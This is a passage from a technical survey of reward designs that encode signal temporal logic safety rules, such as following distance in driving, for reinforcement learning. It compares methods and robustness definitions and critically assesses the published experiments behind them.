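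For a plain "always" rule, adding one number to the state, the lowest margin so far, solves both problems. The reward at each step is the change in that number. In the ten-metre example the lowest margins so far are 20, 8, 2 and 2, so the rewards are 20, −12, −6 and 0. They add up to 2, which is the robustness of the drive. The sum equals the robustness only without discounting, and a rule with a trigger and a deadline requires storing more than one number.

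### Adding recent history to the state

*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) gave an early general solution. It covers formulas of the form "always ψ" or "eventually ψ" up to some final time, where ψ is a smaller formula that spans only a short stretch of time. The length of that stretch is the *horizon* of ψ. When operators are nested, their time bounds add up. For example, "at every moment of the next 7 minutes, visit A within 3 minutes" has a horizon of 10 minutes, but the inner part, "visit A within 3 minutes", has a horizon of only 3.

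If ψ needs τ readings, the last τ readings are enough to score it. Jones and colleagues therefore divide the robot's surroundings into cells and define the state as the list of the last τ cells visited. They call the result a τ-MDP.

The remaining difficulty is the minimum and maximum over time. Ordinary Q-learning sets the value of a step to its reward plus the discounted value of the next step. For "eventually ψ", Jones and colleagues instead use the larger of the score of ψ on the latest stretch and the discounted value of the next step. For "always ψ", they use the smaller. The program waits until an episode ends, then works backwards through it. Jones and colleagues prove that the Q-values converge to the correct ones under the usual conditions on the learning rate.

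They used this algorithm to compare two objectives, the probability of satisfying the formula and the expected robustness. A simulated robot moved up, down, left or right with some error in its heading. In the first task, it had to reach a blue region within 20 time units and then stay out of blue regions for a while. In the second, it had to enter both a blue and a green region every 4 time units, over an interval of 12 time units.

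| Task | Objective in training | Share of runs satisfied | Mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach blue once | probability | 1 | 0.2287 |
| Reach blue once | robustness | 1 | 0.2617 |
| Alternate blue and green | probability | 0 | −0.6432 |
| Alternate blue and green | robustness | 1 | 0.1052 |

The surprising result in the third row comes from limited training. The policy that maximises the probability of success would succeed at least as often as any other, but the algorithm is sure to find it only with unlimited training, and here it had 1,200 episodes. Under the probability objective, a run that almost alternated between the regions scored 0, the same as a run that came nowhere close, so the search was close to random until it happened on a success. Under the robustness objective, the near miss got a less negative score than the worse run, so the algorithm could improve on it.

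The result therefore supports using robustness to guide training, but is weaker evidence on whether robustness is the right thing to maximise (the section on what such a reward cannot ensure covers an objection to expected robustness). The comparison is also small. Jones and colleagues ran each trained policy 500 times, which shows how reliable that policy is but not how often retraining would produce one as good.

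The drawback of the method is the number of states it creates. If the robot can stay where it is or move to one of four neighbouring cells, a grid of 100 cells has up to 12,500 histories of length 4 and about 195 million of length 10. A neural network doesn't need a table of them, but its input still grows with the horizon. At ten readings per second, a 3-second deadline means about 30 past readings of every relevant quantity.

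Other features of a rule lengthen the history further. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, require the formula to hold even if the signal arrives up to δ steps late, so they store δ additional readings. They also point out that a formula not wrapped in a single outer "always" or "eventually" needs a history as long as its entire horizon.

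### A sum that behaves like a minimum

Jones and colleagues changed the learning algorithm to suit the objective. A year later, Aksaray and colleagues kept the τ-MDP but changed the objective to suit ordinary Q-learning. They rely on an approximation known as log-sum-exp:

min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log( e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ) )

The smallest x produces by far the largest term in the sum. The larger β is, the closer the approximation. Aksaray and colleagues drop the logarithm and the factor 1/β because they don't affect which drive scores highest. This leaves a sum over steps, in which the reward for a step with margin x is −e^(−βx). For "eventually", the reward is e^(βx).

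With β = 1, drive A now totals about −149 and drive B about −6, so drive B, which keeps the rule, scores higher. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) shows that the approximate minimum can be up to (log n)/β below the true one. For ten steps and β = 1, that bound is 2.3. Drive B's error reaches the bound because all its margins are equal, so its approximate robustness is −1.8, which wrongly suggests a violation.

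Raising β to 10 shrinks the error to 0.23 and restores the correct sign. But the worst step of drive A then gets a reward of about −5 × 10²¹ and each of its other steps about −10⁻¹³, and a neural network can hardly learn from rewards on such different scales. Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, avoid the problem by replacing the robustness in the exponent with 1 for satisfied or 0 for violated. Under "always", each step gets −e^(−β) if the latest stretch satisfies the inner formula and −1 if it doesn't. This keeps the rewards small, but a slight violation gets the same −1 as a severe one.

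Venkataraman and colleagues justify dropping the logarithm by noting that it is an increasing function. This justification holds if each policy always produces the same drive. If chance is involved, the average of a logarithm can rank policies differently from the average of the sum inside it. Suppose one policy always keeps a lowest margin of 1 metre, and another ends up with 0 or 3 metres, each half the time. The second has the higher expected robustness, 1.5 against 1. But in a single step with β = 1, the exponential reward averages −0.52 for the second policy and −0.37 for the first, so training favours the first. That preference may be desirable for a safety rule. Under "eventually", the exponent has the opposite sign, so the reward favours variable robustness over steady robustness with the same average.

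Venkataraman and colleagues also replace the stored history with a few bookkeeping variables. This makes the state much smaller, but their method covers only part of the logic.

### One reward at the end of the drive

In their work on Truncated Linear Temporal Logic (TLTL), Li and colleagues use the robustness of a complete trajectory as a single *end-of-episode reward*, instead of giving a reward at each step. This suits a learning algorithm without a critic, and they chose relative entropy policy search (REPS). REPS samples a batch of trajectories, weights each one in proportion to e^(R/η), where R is its reward, and moves the policy towards the weighted average of the sampled controls. If η = 1 and three trajectories have robustness 2, 1 and −3, their weights are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. REPS sets η automatically to keep the policy from changing too much in one update.

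Li and colleagues tested the reward on a simulated arm with three joints, using four random seeds. In the first task, the tip of the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the second, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order, without returning to any of them, and avoid three obstacles. They compared robustness with two hand-designed rewards for each task. One gave fixed amounts, such as 5 for reaching the goal and −2 for touching an obstacle. The other was a weighted sum of distances, with weights chosen by a grid search.

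On the first task, the tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness. On the second, robustness did much better, and the reward with fixed amounts failed to produce a useful policy. But Li and colleagues compared the policies by their robustness, which was also one of the rewards being tested. They had sensible reasons, since the rewards have different scales and a positive robustness guarantees that the arm has done the task. A satisfaction rate would have been more neutral because it gives no credit for extra margin, but they report none for the simulated tasks.

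Li and colleagues' experiment with a real robot used a more independent measure, which was whether the robot completed its task. A Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster slot and open its gripper at the right moment. After 80 updates with ten trajectories each, the policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten trials, while the policy trained on a hand-designed reward never learned when to open the gripper. The researchers had tuned that reward by hand because a thorough search for weights isn't feasible on a physical robot. The result may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of tuning as to any flaw in the reward's form.

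An end-of-episode reward can use any TLTL formula, however deeply nested, and the score is exact. But in a two-minute drive with ten actions per second, all 1,200 actions share one score, and under "always" a single moment determines it. The algorithm therefore needs many drives to learn which actions mattered.

### Sliding windows

In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019) criticised both earlier approaches, objecting that a τ-MDP grows exponentially with the horizon and that a reward for the whole episode influences all of its states equally. They proposed a *sliding-window reward*, which scores short pieces of the trajectory.

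The formula must have an outer "always" or "eventually" without a time limit. The program removes this outer operator and collects a window of consecutive states. For each step in the window, it scores the inner formula on the states from that step to the window's end and uses the score as that step's reward. The rewards are therefore delayed until the window fills.

Where the window ends can change a step's reward, as with the rule "always, within one step, eventually the gap is at least 14 metres". The margins in the earlier example were 16, 4, −2 and 1. If the window covers all four steps, the rewards are 16, 4, 1 and 1. If it ends after the third step, the reward for that step is −2, because the window excludes the recovery one step later, and the car is penalised for a dip that the rule permits.

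A plain "always" rule has a more serious problem. Removing the outer operator leaves only the predicate, so the reward at each step is that step's margin. The sliding-window reward is then the sum of these margins, which ranks drive A above drive B.

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh ran two experiments. The first used cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The usual reward gives 1 for each step in which the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. A policy can collect this reward while the cart drifts slowly towards the edge, as long as the episode ends before it gets there. The STL formula required the pole to stay within 2 degrees, the cart to stay within half a unit, and the cart's speed to eventually fall almost to zero. With a window of 15 steps, the policy trained on this formula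 balanced the pole for longer than the one trained on the usual reward, even early in training. The comparison is fair because performance was measured by episode length, which the usual reward directly encourages.

The second experiment is less convincing. A simulated quadrotor had to come within 5 centimetres of a goal inside 5 seconds, while keeping its rotation below 5 degrees per second. The simulator ran at 200 steps per second, so each 100-step window covered only half a second, and the reward was in effect for being at the goal within that time. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh report that the policy learned faster and reached a higher reward than one trained on a hand-tuned penalty for distance and motion. But each policy collected its own type of reward, and the two rewards were rescaled for the graph, so the curves show that training worked in both cases but not which quadrotor flew better.

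Neither this experiment nor Li and colleagues' involved road driving. Results for both rewards on driving tasks are in the section on ranking safety above progress and comfort.

### Reward machines

After another car cuts in, a driver needs to remember only that a recovery is under way and how long it has lasted, not the last 30 gaps. A *reward machine* stores this sort of information. It is a small automaton that runs alongside the simulator and changes state when certain events occur. For the cut-in rule, the machine might have the states "normal", "recovering" and "failed". A cut-in moves it from "normal" to "recovering", a restored gap moves it back, and a missed deadline moves it to "failed". The reward depends on these transitions, and the policy receives the machine's state along with the gap and the speeds, so the Markov property holds again.

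In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) let the designer draw the reward machine and use STL only to define its events. A formula's final robustness is often unknown in the middle of a drive, so their monitor computes a lower and an upper bound on it. For instance, after margins of 20, 8 and 2, the final robustness of an "always" rule can be at most 2, but how low it might fall is unknown. An event can fire when the lower bound rises above a threshold or the upper bound drops below a threshold.

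Gómez Ruiz and colleagues advise against using the running score of a long formula as a reward at each step, because partway through an episode that score gives little information about the outcome. They use such formulas only to judge finished episodes. The event formulas cover short windows ending at the present step, so their scores are available immediately and can be part of the policy's input. The designer can also run several machines in parallel and use a weighted sum of their rewards, but this brings back the need to set trade-offs by hand. They test the method in a grid world with a key and a door, in cart-pole, and in highway-env, a simple motorway simulator. It is the only 2026 method described here that was tested on a driving task.

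In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) build the reward machine from the formula itself. The designer writes the rule in STL, and a program translates it into a timed automaton, which is a set of locations with a clock. Some locations are *accepting*, meaning the rule is on course to hold. If the formula contains an "or", the policy chooses a branch with an extra action. If it contains an "and", the automaton splits into copies that must all succeed.

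In the worked example, a point on a line must eventually reach the region from 3 to 5 and, from then on, return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. The machine uses a probability that the point is inside the region, rather than a yes-or-no verdict. This probability rises from 0 at half a unit outside the region to 0.5 at the edge and 1 at half a unit inside. When there is some chance that the point is outside, half of that probability moves to a new copy with its clock at zero, which then waits for the point to return. The reward is 0.1 times the total probability in accepting locations.

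| Step | Position | Chance of being inside | On course | Waiting for a return | Failed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | not used yet | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At the first step, the policy uses its extra action to declare that the region counts as reached. From the second step on, the point never leaves the region, so it satisfies the rule. It still permanently loses a tenth of the probability because it stayed near the edges for more than 1 time unit. The machine therefore rewards a safety margin without computing the formula's robustness.

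Under this reward scheme, a run that earns the full amount at every step has a return of exactly 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The converse doesn't hold, because a robot that needs time to reach its target earns nothing on the way, so it can satisfy the formula on every run and still have a return below 1. The scheme also uses a weaker discount in non-accepting locations, which ties the expected return to the probability of satisfaction. But in their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 everywhere for simplicity.

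They tested the method on five control problems from the Gymnasium library, none of which is a driving task: cart-pole, two simulated arms called Reacher and Pusher, a Fetch manipulator and an Adroit hand. All five used the same rule, which required a single rescaled position to exceed 3, later fall below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. A harder version also required the position to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after each visit to a target.

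The baselines were policies that received the last 5, 50 or 500 positions as additional input, and a recurrent network, which builds its own summary of the past. Their reward at each step was the running robustness of the formula. Bozkurt and colleagues trained every method with the same algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) for 400,000 steps on each of five random seeds, and tested the policies on 100 episodes after every 5,000 steps.

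Without the deadline, the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the baselines everywhere except on Fetch, where the baselines were competitive. With the deadline, the baselines did much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near the best possible satisfaction rate. A variant that used yes-or-no verdicts instead of probabilities satisfied the rule about as often, but usually with less robustness. The highest possible robustness was 1.5, which a policy reaches by turning round halfway between the target's edge at 3 and the limit at 6.

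These results appear as learning curves without a table of final values. The curves are smoothed with a filter that keeps the highest nearby value, which hides temporary collapses in performance. More importantly, the baselines differ from the reward machine in both memory and reward. No baseline combined the machine's memory with a robustness reward, so the experiment cannot show which of the two made the difference. The running robustness is also a weak baseline, given Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' warning about it.

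Bozkurt and colleagues' printed definition of robustness takes the maximum for "and", which must be a slip, since "and" requires the minimum. They computed their scores with an existing monitoring library, so the slip probably didn't affect the results.

The main acknowledged limitation is memory. Every condition with a deadline can add an entry to the machine's list, which held up to 50 entries in the experiments. When the list is full, the program discards new entries and counts them as failures. In dense traffic, each vehicle that cuts in would start its own deadline.

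### Tubes

Before training begins, Jagabathula and colleagues construct a *spatiotemporal tube*, a region of permitted states that moves and changes shape over time. Its construction guarantees that every trajectory inside it satisfies the formula, so the policy only has to stay in the tube. Because the tube changes over time, the policy needs the current time as an additional input, but it doesn't need any history.

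For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius R(t), the reward is

r = k × (R(t) − distance from the state to c(t))

where k is a positive constant. The reward is highest at the centre, zero at the edge and negative outside. If the tube is a box with separate limits for each state variable, the program computes the distance to the nearer limit for each variable and adds these distances up, each with its own weight.

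Both versions bring back the problem of sums. In a box, a margin of +3 in one variable and −1 in another gives a positive reward for a state outside the tube. Over time, many steps near the centre can outweigh a brief excursion. Jagabathula and colleagues observed such an excursion in one of their three tests:

| Task | Time to construct the tube | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot: two goals in set time intervals, two obstacles | about 1 minute | about 1 hour |
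| Cart-pole: swing the pole up, then visit two places on schedule | about 25 seconds | about 15 minutes |
| Spacecraft: one of two waypoints, then a goal | 0.91 seconds | about 15 minutes |

A Turtlebot is a small wheeled robot, and none of the tasks involves a road or traffic. The excursion occurred on cart-pole between seconds 10 and 12, when the formula required the cart to be at its first destination. A trajectory can leave the tube and still satisfy the formula, and Jagabathula and colleagues report that this one did. They present the episode as an advantage, because the policy steered back into the tube, whereas some analytical controllers would have failed altogether. But they concede that such an excursion could cause a collision in a safety-critical setting and that their method offers no hard guarantee against it.

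The evidence for the method is a set of trajectories from trained policies, without satisfaction rates over many runs. The comparison with earlier reinforcement learning methods is a checklist of features, such as whether a method covers all of STL. The spacecraft test, however, directly compares the learned policy with an analytical controller that uses the same kind of tube. That controller needs no training, but it exceeded the actuators' limit of 700 newton-metres. The learned policy cannot exceed the limit because its output is bounded.

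The tube is hard to use for driving because it has to exist before the drive starts. That is possible if the obstacles and the timetable are known in advance, but a driving rule usually refers to other vehicles, and nobody knows beforehand when one will cut in. Jagabathula and colleagues leave dynamic environments with several agents to future work.

### Memory, reward frequency and formulas covered

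| Method | What the policy must store | When the reward arrives | Formulas covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | the last τ cells and the time left | after the episode, with an update for each step | one outer "always" or "eventually" around a formula with a short horizon |
| Aksaray and colleagues | the last τ states | every step | the same form, with less freedom inside |
| Li and colleagues | the time step | once per episode | all of TLTL |
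| Balakrishnan and Deshmukh | nothing extra; the program buffers 15 or 100 steps | for every step, once the window is full | an outer "always" or "eventually" without a time limit |
| Gómez Ruiz and colleagues | the machine's state and recent robustness scores | every step, according to the machine's transitions | short STL formulas as events in a machine that the designer draws |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | a list of clocks and location probabilities, 50 entries in the tests | every step | all of STL, until the list is full |
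| Jagabathula and colleagues | the current time | every step | all of STL, if a tube can be constructed in advance |

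## When one requirement hides the others

Suppose a rule requires a car to keep its distance and to stay near the centre of its lane. The normalised margins are 0.2 for distance and 0.6 for lane position, so the robustness is the smaller value, 0.2. It stays at 0.2 if the car steers closer to the centre and the lane margin rises to 0.9, or if the car drifts and the lane margin falls to 0.3. Only the requirement with the smallest margin sets the reward, an effect called dominance (many papers call it shadowing). The learning algorithm gets no signal about lane position until the lane margin drops below 0.2, and then it gets none about distance.

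This does more damage after a violation than it does here, where both requirements hold throughout. Suppose the distance margin is −0.5 in dense traffic, where the car cannot drop back at once, and the lane margin is −0.3. Steering back to the centre repairs the lane violation, but the robustness stays at −0.5, so the reward is the same as for doing nothing. An equality is an extreme case because its margin can never exceed zero (the braking-model example later treats equalities separately).

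"Always" has the same effect over time. Drive A in the previous section had nine margins of +3 and one of −5, so its robustness was −5. The other nine could all have been −4.9 without changing the score. If the drive had gone on for another hour, careful driving could not have raised the score above −5.

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the minimum. Each needs to define only a formula for "and". "Always" applies that formula across time steps instead of across requirements, and "or" and "eventually" use the same formulas with the signs of the inputs and the result reversed.

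### Log-sum-exp

The log-sum-exp approximation from the previous section lets every margin contribute, and its parameter β sets how closely it follows the minimum. With β = 1, the score rises from −0.44 to −0.31 to −0.20 as the lane margin goes from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9. Lane position now affects the score, but all three scores are negative even though both requirements hold. With β = 10, the scores are 0.169, 0.198 and 0.200. They are correctly positive, but the smaller margin again determines the score almost entirely, and raising the lane margin from 0.6 to 0.9 adds only 0.002.

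The approximation underestimates robustness for "and" and "always", so a positive score means that the rule holds. It overestimates robustness for "or" and "eventually". With β = 1, for example, an "or" over margins of −0.2 and −0.6 scores +0.31 even though neither condition holds. A formula that mixes these operators is therefore certain to hold only if its score exceeds the largest possible error.

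### What no definition can combine

In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) prove that no definition of robustness for "and" can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. A definition is *sound* if its sign always shows whether the formula holds, and *idempotent* if several equal margins combine to that same margin.

The proof starts with a distance margin of zero and a positive lane margin. The score must then be zero, because it changes sign when the distance margin does. The same holds with the two margins swapped. So if both margins start at zero, raising only one leaves the score at zero. If the score were a smooth function of the margins, raising both by the same tiny amount would then change it by much less than that amount. But idempotence requires the score to rise by exactly that amount.

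Varnai and Dimarogonas give up smoothness at points where two margins tie for lowest. When the margins ρ₁ to ρₙ are all positive, their score is a weighted average:

score = Σ wᵢρᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = e^(−ν(ρᵢ − ρ_min)/ρ_min)

A requirement whose margin is far above the lowest gets almost no weight. If the lowest margin is negative, a similar formula first converts every margin to a negative number, so the score stays negative.

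This definition also has *shadow-lifting*: when all margins are equal and not zero, raising any one of them raises the score. The property doesn't cover unequal margins, where raising one can lower the score. With ν = 3, the value Varnai and Dimarogonas used in their tests, the score in the lane example is 0.218 at a lane margin of 0.3 but 0.200 at 0.9. They acknowledge this flaw and show that any definition with all the properties on their list must share it.

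Experiments tested the definition on a simulated point robot that had to visit two nearby regions every 4 seconds, with 25 training runs per setting. In some settings, a feedback controller guided the search towards the solution.

| Definition | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

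The percentages are the shares of runs that found a feasible solution. Among successful runs, those using the new definition satisfied the task 20–25% sooner than those using the minimum. Without guidance, however, 21 of 25 runs succeeded with the minimum and 15 of 25 with the new definition, so removing dominance didn't make success more likely. With so few runs, chance could explain that gap.

### Arithmetic-geometric mean

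The weakest definition in that test came from Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. It uses one kind of mean when the rule holds and another when it fails:

- if every margin is positive, score = ((1 + ρ₁) × … × (1 + ρₙ))^(1/n) − 1
- otherwise, score = the sum of the negative margins, divided by n

The margins must first be normalised to between −1 and 1. In the lane example, the scores are 0.249, 0.386 and 0.510, so lane position has a clear effect. Mehdipour and colleagues prove that the definition is sound. But once any requirement fails, the sum no longer includes the requirements that hold. If the distance margin is −0.2, the score is −0.1 for every positive lane margin.

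The switch between formulas also makes the score jump. With a lane margin of 0.6, it goes from about 0 to 0.26 as the distance margin crosses zero. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that such jumps caused the poor results in their test. The minimum has corners, where its slope changes abruptly, but it never jumps. Some papers call both definitions "not smooth", which hides this difference.

Averaging over a long drive dilutes violations. One margin of −0.5 in 1,200 otherwise safe steps gives a score of about −0.0004. The sign is correct, but the learner receives almost the same score as it would for a trivial breach.

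Mehdipour and colleagues tested the definition in planning, without reinforcement learning. A simulated robot had to visit two regions in set time intervals. They computed one plan that maximised log-sum-exp robustness and another that maximised the new score, then added random noise to the controls in 100 simulations. The first plan failed in 58% of cases and the second in 41%. The second plan kept the robot in each region for several steps, so noise at one step was less likely to ruin the visit. This helps with "eventually" rules, which were the only kind in the task, so the result is little evidence about a safety rule that must hold at every moment.

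### Sums and products

*Temporal Logic as Filtering*, a 2016 paper by Rodionova, Bartocci, Nickovic and Grosu, treats temporal operators like the filters that engineers use to smooth a noisy signal. In the sum-and-product version, addition replaces the maximum and multiplication replaces the minimum. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh used this definition in their sliding-window method. For "and", the score is simply

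score = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ

Multiplying the margins in the lane example gives 0.06, 0.12 and 0.18. Every requirement affects the score unless another's margin is exactly zero. However, margins of −0.2 and −0.6 also multiply to +0.12, so a car that breaks both requirements can score the same as one that keeps both. Rescaling the margins to between 0 and 1 before multiplying avoids this, but the sign of the score then no longer shows whether a requirement was broken. "Eventually" becomes a weighted sum of the margins over the window. With equal weights that add up to 1, the earlier margins of 10, −2, −8 and −5 give −1.25, even though the margin of 10 satisfies the rule.

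### A definition made for rewards

Singh and Saha designed their definition specifically for reinforcement learning. They introduced it in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and extended the work in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* (2025). The starting point is that the minimum of two numbers equals half of their sum minus their difference. Singh and Saha soften the difference and extend the formula to n margins:

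score = (ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ × erf(μδ)) / n

Here δ is the gap between the highest and lowest margins, and erf is the Gaussian error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The score is the mean with a deduction for imbalance. Singh and Saha set μ to 0.3 and keep the score smooth by computing δ with log-sum-exp approximations of the maximum and minimum, using a sharpness of η = 300.

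Under this definition, the lane example gives 0.248, 0.373 and 0.468. But the definition is not sound, because a car that violates a requirement can still get a positive score. A car with a distance margin of −0.2 and a lane margin of 0.6 scores +0.094, which is higher than the 0.075 for a car that satisfies both requirements with margins of 0.05 and 0.1.

| Definition | Distance 0.2, lane 0.3 | Distance 0.2, lane 0.6 | Distance 0.2, lane 0.9 | Distance −0.2, lane 0.6 |
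|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimum | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | −0.200 |
| log-sum-exp, β = 1 | −0.444 | −0.313 | −0.203 | −0.571 |
| log-sum-exp, β = 10 | 0.169 | 0.198 | 0.200 | −0.200 |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | 0.218 | 0.201 | 0.200 | −0.200 |
| arithmetic-geometric mean | 0.249 | 0.386 | 0.510 | −0.100 |
| product | 0.060 | 0.120 | 0.180 | −0.120 |
| Singh and Saha, μ = 0.3 | 0.248 | 0.373 | 0.468 | +0.094 |

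Singh and Saha argue that a reward doesn't need soundness, because training on a rule too strict for any controller to satisfy can still produce good behaviour, even though every score is negative. They are right about such rules, but this justifies only a reward whose zero point is in the wrong place, not one that ranks a violation above compliance. Their own guarantee is weaker than soundness. The score is positive if all margins are positive and negative if their sum is negative. If some margins are negative but the sum is positive, the score can have either sign.

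The problem is worse over time because the deduction for imbalance is divided by the number of steps. Under this definition of "always", drive A, which violates the rule by 5 metres, scores 1.40, while drive B, which never violates it, scores 0.5. Adding the margins produced the same wrong ranking.

Normalisation matters too, because with two requirements and μ = 0.3, the score starts to fall once the better margin exceeds the worse by about 1.8. For example, if the worse margin is 0.2, raising the better one from 2.0 to 3.2 lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.50.

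### Brackets and online cost

The minimum gives the same result however an engineer groups three requirements. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that a measure with shadow-lifting cannot have this property. For example, with a distance margin of 0.2 and lane and speed margins of 0.6 each, the arithmetic-geometric mean gives 0.454 if all three are combined at once, 0.489 if distance and lane are combined first, and 0.386 if lane and speed are combined first. Because the grouping implicitly weights the requirements, the engineer should fix it before training.

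A program can compute all these definitions fast enough to use them during a drive. For most of them, it can update running totals at each new reading instead of reprocessing the whole window.

| Definition | Does a positive score guarantee satisfaction? | Does every requirement affect the score? | Work at each new reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimum | yes | only the lowest | update a short list of candidates for the minimum |
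| log-sum-exp | for "and" and "always" only | yes, but very little if β is large | update a sum of exponentials |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | yes | yes, but sometimes in the wrong direction | recompute all weights if the minimum changes |
| arithmetic-geometric mean | yes | yes while all hold, otherwise only the violated ones | update a sum of logarithms and a sum of violations |
| sums and products | no, if margins can be negative | yes, unless another is zero | update a sum or a product |
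| Singh and Saha | no | yes, except at isolated points | update the mean and two sums of exponentials |

*Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control* (Ahmad, 2026) gives lower and upper bounds on the final arithmetic-geometric score of a drive still in progress, much as Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' monitor does for ordinary robustness.

### Singh and Saha's experiments

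Singh and Saha trained six simulated robots from the Gym library with soft actor-critic, using each definition in turn to compute the reward. Five of the rules required the robot to reach a minimum speed within a short time and to keep its posture, such as height or joint angle, within limits. HalfCheetah's rule had only the speed requirement. The table gives the mean distance covered over 100 test episodes, with the number of episodes that satisfied the safety limits in brackets.

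| Robot | Minimum | Arithmetic-geometric mean | Log-sum-exp | Varnai and Dimarogonas | Singh and Saha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 307.7 | 406.3 | 111.9 | 471.3 | 541.9 |
| Hopper | 12.1 (99) | 12.7 (0) | 0.0 (0) | 14.0 (100) | 17.3 (100) |
| Ant | 35.0 (99) | 40.0 (100) | 0.3 (100) | 38.6 (100) | 85.0 (100) |
| Walker | 8.6 (99) | −0.1 (0) | −0.1 (0) | −4.5 (94) | 18.7 (100) |
| Swimmer | −1.6 (100) | 0.8 (100) | 0.3 (100) | 0.1 (3) | 7.2 (99) |
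| Humanoid | 6.7 (99) | 18.4 (100) | 2.3 (100) | 7.9 (100) | 26.8 (100) |

Policies trained with the new definition travelled farthest on all six robots, and they were as safe as any others except for one failed episode on Swimmer. Singh and Saha measured safety with the ordinary minimum, so the unsound training score didn't inflate the safety results.

The size of the advantage is less certain, because Singh and Saha tuned μ and η for their own definition but took the other definitions' parameters from earlier papers. The log-sum-exp baseline used β = 1, which allows an error of about 3 over a 21-step window, larger than most of the posture margins. The arithmetic-geometric baseline is also doubtful. In a worked example with margins of −0.44, 0.52 and 0.90, Singh and Saha report a score of −2.01 for it, but the published formula can't give a value below the lowest margin.

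Testing over 100 episodes also doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. For HalfCheetah, a separate table in the same paper gives a distance of 416.1, not 541.9, for the new definition after one million training steps. The lower figure is less than Varnai and Dimarogonas's definition achieved in the main comparison.

Measuring distance travelled also favours averaging. The rules asked for a modest speed. Under the minimum, extra speed adds nothing to the reward once posture has the lowest margin, but under Singh and Saha's definition it keeps adding to it. Average robustness was correspondingly lower than with the minimum on Ant (0.30 against 0.32), Humanoid (0.27 against 0.28) and Walker (0.59 against 0.71). Singh and Saha accept a smaller safety margin in exchange for faster movement, as long as the limits hold. On a road, a designer may not want speed to make up for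 reduced clearance at all, which is one reason to rank requirements by priority instead.

None of these comparisons used a road vehicle. Varnai and Dimarogonas found faster training with a point robot, Mehdipour and colleagues found gains under noise with a planar robot, and Singh and Saha found gains on general locomotion tasks. Singh and Saha name self-driving cars as future work.

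## Ranking safety above progress and comfort

A reward based only on keeping a safe distance favours a car that stays parked. If the car ahead drives off at 25 metres per second, the parked car's margin under the ten-metre rule grows by 25 metres every second, and a car that follows can't match its score. Capping the margin lets a following car tie at best, because the parked car then earns the maximum at every step. The reward therefore also needs a term that rewards progress, and passengers will want a smooth ride.

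The designer can write progress into the formula, for example as "and eventually the car reaches the exit". The robustness is then the smaller of the progress and distance margins, so the policy can learn only from that margin. Alternatively, the designer can score safety, progress and comfort separately and combine the scores outside the formula.

### Weights and priorities

The simplest way to combine the objectives is a weighted sum, but whatever the weights, a large enough time saving can outweigh a safety violation. Suppose a reward subtracts 4 points for each metre by which the car falls short of the safe distance and 1 point for each second of travel. A hasty drive that once falls short by 2 metres but arrives 10 seconds sooner then scores 2 points more than a careful drive. If the penalty per metre is raised to 6, the hasty drive scores higher only if it saves more than 12 seconds.

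A *priority order* compares drives by safety first, then by progress if they are equally safe, and then by comfort if they also tie on progress, so saved time can never make up for a violation. Raw robustness doesn't work as the safety score in this order, because a drive with a lowest margin of 5.01 metres would rank above one with 5.00 metres regardless of when either arrived, and the parked car would again rank first. Progress matters only if ties on safety are common, so the safety score must treat all sufficiently safe drives as equal. Both a true-or-false verdict and a margin capped at zero do this.

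A weighted sum can reproduce a priority order if it adds up verdicts on whole episodes. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, judge trained policies by such a sum:

F = safety + ½ × goal + ¼ × comfort

The safety and goal scores are each 1 or 0 for the episode, and the comfort score is the average share of time for which the comfort requirements hold. An unsafe episode scores at most 0.75 in total, and a safe one at least 1. A safe episode that misses the goal scores at most 1.25, and a safe episode that reaches it scores at least 1.5.

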